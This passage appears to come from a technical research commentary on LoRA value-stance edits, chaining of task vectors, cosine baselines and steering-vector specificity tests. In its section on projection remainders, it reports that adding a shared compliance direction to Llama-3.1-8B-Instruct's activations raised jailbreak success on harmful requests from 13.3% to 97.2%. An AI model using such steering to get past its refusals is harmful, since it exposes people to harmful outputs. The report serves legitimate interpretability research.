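These add up to zero, so P_AB + P_BC = a − c = −P_CA. Chaining the honesty-over-justice edit with the justice-over-autonomy edit would then be the same as reversing the autonomy-over-honesty edit.

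This also fixes the angles. If all three vectors have length L and any two of them meet at an angle θ, then

|P_AB + P_BC|² = |P_CA|²

2L² + 2L² cos θ = L²

so cos θ = −½ and θ is 120°. For example, if a, b and c are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then P_AB is (1, −1, 0) and P_BC is (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, which gives a cosine of −0.5.

When the lengths differ, the individual angles change but still average 120°. Three vectors that sum to zero form the sides of a triangle when placed end to end. The angles between them are the triangle's exterior angles, which always add up to 360°. The geometry therefore can't be additive if all three angles are close to 90°.

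"Above 80°" doesn't rule out 120°. Agarwal and Choudhury also call the vectors "nearly orthogonal", which suggests angles close to 90°, but they don't give the exact figures. The predicted angles also depend on the sign convention. If they had used honesty over autonomy instead of the trained stance, the predicted angle with each of the other vectors would be 60°, and "above 80°" would contradict it. The three cosines, with their signs, would show whether the measured angles fit the prediction.

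Leftover instruction-following could also bring the angles closer to 90°. Suppose the projection removed too little, so that each vector still contains the same extra part s, at right angles to the value vectors. The cosine becomes

(|s|² − ½L²) / (|s|² + L²)

which is zero when s is about 0.7 times as long as the preference part. The vectors would then look orthogonal even though the preferences inside them were perfectly additive. Adding P_AB and P_BC would still give a − c, plus some extra instruction-following, so this can't explain why chaining failed.

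### Orthogonal vectors can still chain

Near-orthogonality doesn't explain the failure. Under the linear approximation, a weight change shifts the choice between honesty and autonomy in proportion to its dot product with a gradient g. Suppose g is (1, 1), P_AB is (1, 0) and P_BC is (0, 1). P_AB and P_BC are orthogonal, but each makes the model more likely to choose honesty, and their sum has twice the effect of either. Chaining fails if the combined vector has too small a component along g, and the angle between P_AB and P_BC doesn't determine whether it does.

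Other researchers have used near-orthogonality to explain why weight changes can be added together successfully. In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025), LoRA changes for mathematics and medicine had cosines between 0.002 and 0.11, depending on the layer and matrix. Adding them gave a perplexity of 439 on the two domains, compared with 483 for a single LoRA change trained on both. But that experiment only required each change to keep working in its own domain, whereas chaining requires two changes to produce the right answers on a kind of dilemma that neither was trained on.

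Whether they can do this depends on what each model learned. As with a flipped model, a model trained for honesty over justice may have learned to pick honest options or to avoid just ones. The model trained on the other stance may likewise have learned to pick the options favouring one value or to avoid those favouring the other. The table shows what each combination should do on a dilemma between honesty and autonomy.

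| Learned from honesty over justice | Learned from justice over autonomy | Result on honesty v. autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick honest options | Pick just options | Honesty |
| Pick honest options | Avoid autonomous options | Honesty |
| Avoid just options | Avoid autonomous options | Honesty |
| Avoid just options | Pick just options | No preference |

If these habits carried over to new dilemmas, chaining would fail only when both models had learned about justice and nothing else. The two vectors would then be nearly opposite, which doesn't fit the reported angles well. It seems more likely that the habits don't carry over. An honest option may look different when the other option respects someone's autonomy than when the other option is fair. "Justice" may also mean leniency in one dataset, as in the homework dilemma, and applying the same rules to everyone in the other.

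One could check this by testing the unedited model trained for honesty over justice on the dilemmas between honesty and autonomy. If it scores about 50%, it has learned nothing useful for chaining.

Larger models can combine these preferences in their behaviour, at least roughly. With no stance in the prompt, GPT-5-mini's choices in English amount to odds of 1.31 for honesty over justice and 2.28 for justice over autonomy. If each value had a fixed strength, the odds for honesty over autonomy would be the product of these, 3.0, or 75%. The actual figure was 70%. In the other four languages, the same calculation gives results 4 to 11 points too high. The three values can therefore be ranked consistently, so an inconsistent ranking doesn't explain the failure to chain. However, GPT-5-mini's answers don't show whether its weights have an additive geometry.

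### How far apart two runs of the same task can be

Unrelated task vectors are usually close to orthogonal, so a wide angle between two stances needs to be compared with the angle expected by chance. The matrices that LoRA changes in the 1B Llama model have about 100 million entries. By a formula from Watanabe and colleagues, two random changes to them would typically have a cosine of about 0.00008. The cosine of 80° is 0.17, about 2,000 times larger, so an angle "above 80°" could reflect anything from chance to a substantial overlap.

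A better baseline is the angle between two models trained on the same stance with different random seeds, since LoRA's random initialisation can make even these nearly perpendicular. If two honesty-over-justice models are 88° apart, then an 88° angle between an honesty-over-justice model and a justice-over-autonomy model is not evidence of how the values are related.

Agarwal and Choudhury don't report this comparison for their dilemmas, but several other teams have made similar measurements on other tasks.

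Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained LoRA changes to the attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a version that used only correct solutions gave almost the same weight change (cosine 0.996) when both began from the same random start. Two runs of one method from different random starts gave weight changes with a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The strongest output directions of these two runs still matched almost perfectly (0.99), but the input directions barely matched (0.07). A model halfway between the two runs had almost the same loss, so the runs had found much the same solution.

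Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. They fine-tuned a multimodal model, Qwen3-Omni, to predict brain scans of people watching television, and repeated the training with 15 seeds. The weight changes from different seeds had an average cosine of only 0.026, but the changes in activations had a cosine of 0.86 by the layer used for prediction, and the changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.93. They recommend comparing LoRA models by their activations instead of their weights.

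The image classifiers mentioned earlier give some evidence the other way. Runs of the same task had an average cosine of 0.424, but Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, found an average of only 0.014 between runs of different tasks on the same model. In that setting, the angle does show whether two changes were for the same task. They explain the overlap between same-task runs by the gradient, which is the same for all of them at the start. In a simplified model of training, every run keeps a component in the downhill direction, so the average cosine between runs is positive, but the argument doesn't establish how large it will be.

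The table lists these figures alongside two others. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares LoRA changes trained on different datasets. Pulici and colleagues compared changes trained on different Wikipedia articles.

| Source | What differed between runs | Mean cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawamoto and colleagues | Seed | 0.424 | 65° |
| Nikolich and colleagues | Seed | 0.07 to 0.36 | 86° to 69° |
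| Ying and colleagues | Seed | 0.026 | 89° |
| *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Dataset | 0.034 | 88° |
| Kawamoto and colleagues | Task | 0.014 | 89° |
| Pulici and colleagues | Article | 0.0066 | 90° |

The angle between two weight changes can also be a poor guide to how similar their training texts were. In Pulici and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between two articles explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how much their weight changes overlapped. Changes trained on closely related articles were almost as orthogonal as changes trained on unrelated ones.

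It's unclear where the Llama stances would fall in this range. Nikolich and colleagues found more overlap at higher learning rates, and the Llama models were trained at a higher rate than any in that experiment. But Ying and colleagues used an even higher rate and found almost no overlap.

Different random starts could also hide an additive geometry. If two runs of the same stance from different starts have a cosine of q, then two stances that would have a cosine of −0.5 from a shared start should have a cosine of roughly −0.5q from different starts. For the values of q in the table, from 0.026 to 0.424, this gives angles between 91° and 102°, which would also count as "above 80°" and perhaps as "nearly orthogonal". This too would explain the angles but not the failed chain.

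These measurements also give a better idea of how much the projection in the reversal method removes. If all the task vectors are equally long and have a cosine of c with one another, the projection coefficient is

α = 2c / (1 + c)

This is 0.05 for a cosine of 0.026 and 0.53 for a cosine of 0.36, compared with 1 in the worked example where the projection removed all of the instruction-following. These estimates are generous because they assume that models trained on different values overlap as much as two runs of the same task.

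Checking this may not require new training. Agarwal and Choudhury trained their DPO models with three seeds each, so they could compare models that have the same stance but different seeds. If those models have a cosine of, say, 0.4 while models with different stances have a cosine near zero, the stances use different directions. If both cosines are near zero, the angles are uninformative. Near-orthogonality would be much stronger evidence against an additive geometry if all the supervised models shared the same random initialisation.

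### The competing-target test

Researchers who study activations have run into a related problem. A vector named after one value may change the model's behaviour as intended while acting on something much broader. The competing-target test in Xu and Sun's *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* checks for this by comparing the vector with one built the same way for a rival value.

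They applied it to Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The steps are:

1. Record the model's activations under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply one of the frameworks. The average difference gives that framework's vector.
2. Steer the model with each vector on new dilemmas, and score every response from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.
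3. Take a framework's score under its own vector and subtract its score under the rival vector. The average over both frameworks is the specificity.
4. Test whether the specificity is below a margin fixed in advance, here 1/12 or about 0.08.

A random vector is the usual control, but it can't show whether the Kantian vector is specific to Kantian values. The Kantian vector might make a model more inclined to discuss ethics of any kind, which would raise the model's Kantian score above its score with a random vector. The utilitarian vector should have the same general effect, so comparing the two cancels it.

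The table's prompting column gives the difference the two instructions made to a framework's score. The steering column gives the highest upper confidence limit on specificity across the six settings tested. The last column shows how often the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses at the stronger setting.

| Model | Prompting | Steering, upper limit | Identical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
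| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 31% |

To see why the vectors were interchangeable, Xu and Sun split each pair into half their sum and half their difference, the same split that separates s and d in an opposed pair of models. The cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was between 0.85 and 0.90, so the difference made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the direction produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, so the "Kantian" vector mostly represented a general instruction to use ethical theory.

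The test can detect specificity when it exists. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice their natural length they separated the tones by 0.22 to 0.28 points.

Using only the difference between the frameworks helped somewhat. At its natural length, the difference vector recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did. At greater lengths, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths before response quality fell too far.

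One weakness is that a language model assigned the scores. A second model's scores led to the same conclusions about specificity, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first model's. The evidence from identical responses doesn't depend on either scorer, but it covers only a minority of cases.

These numbers probably don't carry over to the Llama stances. The framework vectors came from prompts, and nothing in their construction forced them to distinguish one framework from the other. Stance training does force a distinction, because picking the just option over the honest one counts as an error. The successful reversals also show that the stance vectors distinguish the two options on their own dilemmas. Xu and Sun didn't test trained edits, which they say might separate frameworks that their vectors don't. But a stance vector could still distinguish honest from just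 options by some broader feature that also affects other values.

### What projection leaves in a value vector

The closest parallel to the 2026 projection is in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, by Han, Lim and colleagues (2026). (This is not the Han who worked on robot planners.) They built two activation vectors for each of ten values, such as security and achievement, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The "intrinsic" vector came from comparing ordinary answers that expressed the value with answers that didn't. The "prompted" vector came from the same comparison, but with the model instructed to hold that value.

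They then projected each vector out of the other, using the same formula as Agarwal and Choudhury, and steered the model with the remainders. On a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, the full intrinsic vectors raised scores by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and the full prompted vectors raised them by 2.21. After projection, the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.47, while the prompted vectors raised them by 1.62. When the model answered in its own words, both kinds of remainder had about half the effect of the full vectors.

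Some of what remained in the prompted vectors wasn't specific to any one value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with one another. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one set of harmful requests from 13.3% to 97.2%. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but barely helped with strict formatting rules that the model couldn't already follow.

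This supports Agarwal and Choudhury's premise that a value vector can also contain a general tendency to follow instructions. It also shows why researchers have to test what a projection leaves behind. The prompted remainder was orthogonal to the intrinsic vector and changed questionnaire scores effectively, but part of it was compliance.

Which part is useful depends on which vectors one compares. In an opposed pair of models, the preference should be in the difference and everything else in the shared part. For Han and colleagues, the shared part carried the value's meaning. The ten shared directions roughly reproduced the psychologists' circle of values, while the difference directions did not.

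### Steering one value and measuring the others

Abootorabi and colleagues extended this kind of test to 20 values. They steered a model towards each value in turn and measured how its choices changed on the other 19, which gave 380 results. Some vectors have strong effects on all the values, and some values are easy to promote, so they subtracted the averages for each vector and each tested value. If the vectors reflect the psychological theory, the remaining effects should be positive for neighbouring values on the circle and negative for opposing ones.

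Vectors computed from average differences in activations showed this pattern, while vectors optimised to produce the desired answers showed almost none of it.

Stance training also optimises for the desired answers, so it might likewise produce a change that works on its own dilemmas but has no sensible relation to other values. That would fit the value directions' failure to chain. The comparison is loose, however, because each optimised vector acted on one layer and came from about 180 examples, while each Llama stance changed every attention layer and used 3,200. In Abootorabi and colleagues' results, instruction tuning weakened the value structure, lowering the best rank correlation with the theory from 0.51 to 0.33. The raw Llama models haven't been instruction-tuned, so they might be a fairly favourable place to look for that structure.

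Before measuring angles, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one to remove what the vectors shared. This step wouldn't work for the three stances. Subtracting the average from three vectors makes them sum to zero, so the angles between them would average 120° whatever the original vectors were.

### Running a flipped model on the other value pairs

Running the flipped honesty–justice model on the other two sets of dilemmas would help to show which value the edit acts on, and it would also test for an additive geometry, which makes a definite prediction. The flip moves the weights along b − a. If the three value vectors are equally long and at right angles, and the model's choices depend on the same directions, the effect on each kind of choice is proportional to a dot product:

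- justice over honesty: (b − a)·(b − a) = |a|² + |b|²
- justice over autonomy: (b − a)·(b − c) = |b|²
- autonomy over honesty: (b − a)·(c − a) = |a|²

The flip should therefore also make the model favour justice over autonomy and autonomy over honesty, each with half the strength. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| What the flip changed | Honesty v. justice | Justice v. autonomy | Autonomy v. honesty |
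|---|---|---|---|
| The strength of both values | Towards justice | Towards justice, half as strongly | Towards autonomy, half as strongly |
| Only choices between honesty and justice | Towards justice | No change | No change |
| A broader habit, such as preferring leniency | Towards justice, if the just option is lenient | Towards the more lenient option | Towards the more lenient option |

The right baseline is the base model plus the same amount of instruction vector, without subtracting the preference-only vector, because the instruction vector may itself affect which value the model favours in those dilemmas.

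The rival edits are also a useful control. The honesty–justice flip should change choices between honesty and justice much more than flipping either of the other stances at the same strength. A random weight change of the same length would be another useful control, because a general disturbance can look like a shift in values. In Xu and Sun's experiments, random vectors lowered utilitarian scores more than Kantian ones.

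Running three flipped models on all three test sets, with the options in both orders, takes 7,200 answers per language. That is less than a quarter of the number needed for the coarse grid search for a single stance. The results would also help to explain why chaining failed. If each flip affects only its own kind of dilemma, adding two preference-only vectors is unlikely to change choices on a third kind. If the flips shift the other choices as predicted, the vectors contain what chaining needs, and the failure probably came from leftover position bias or interference between the two edits.
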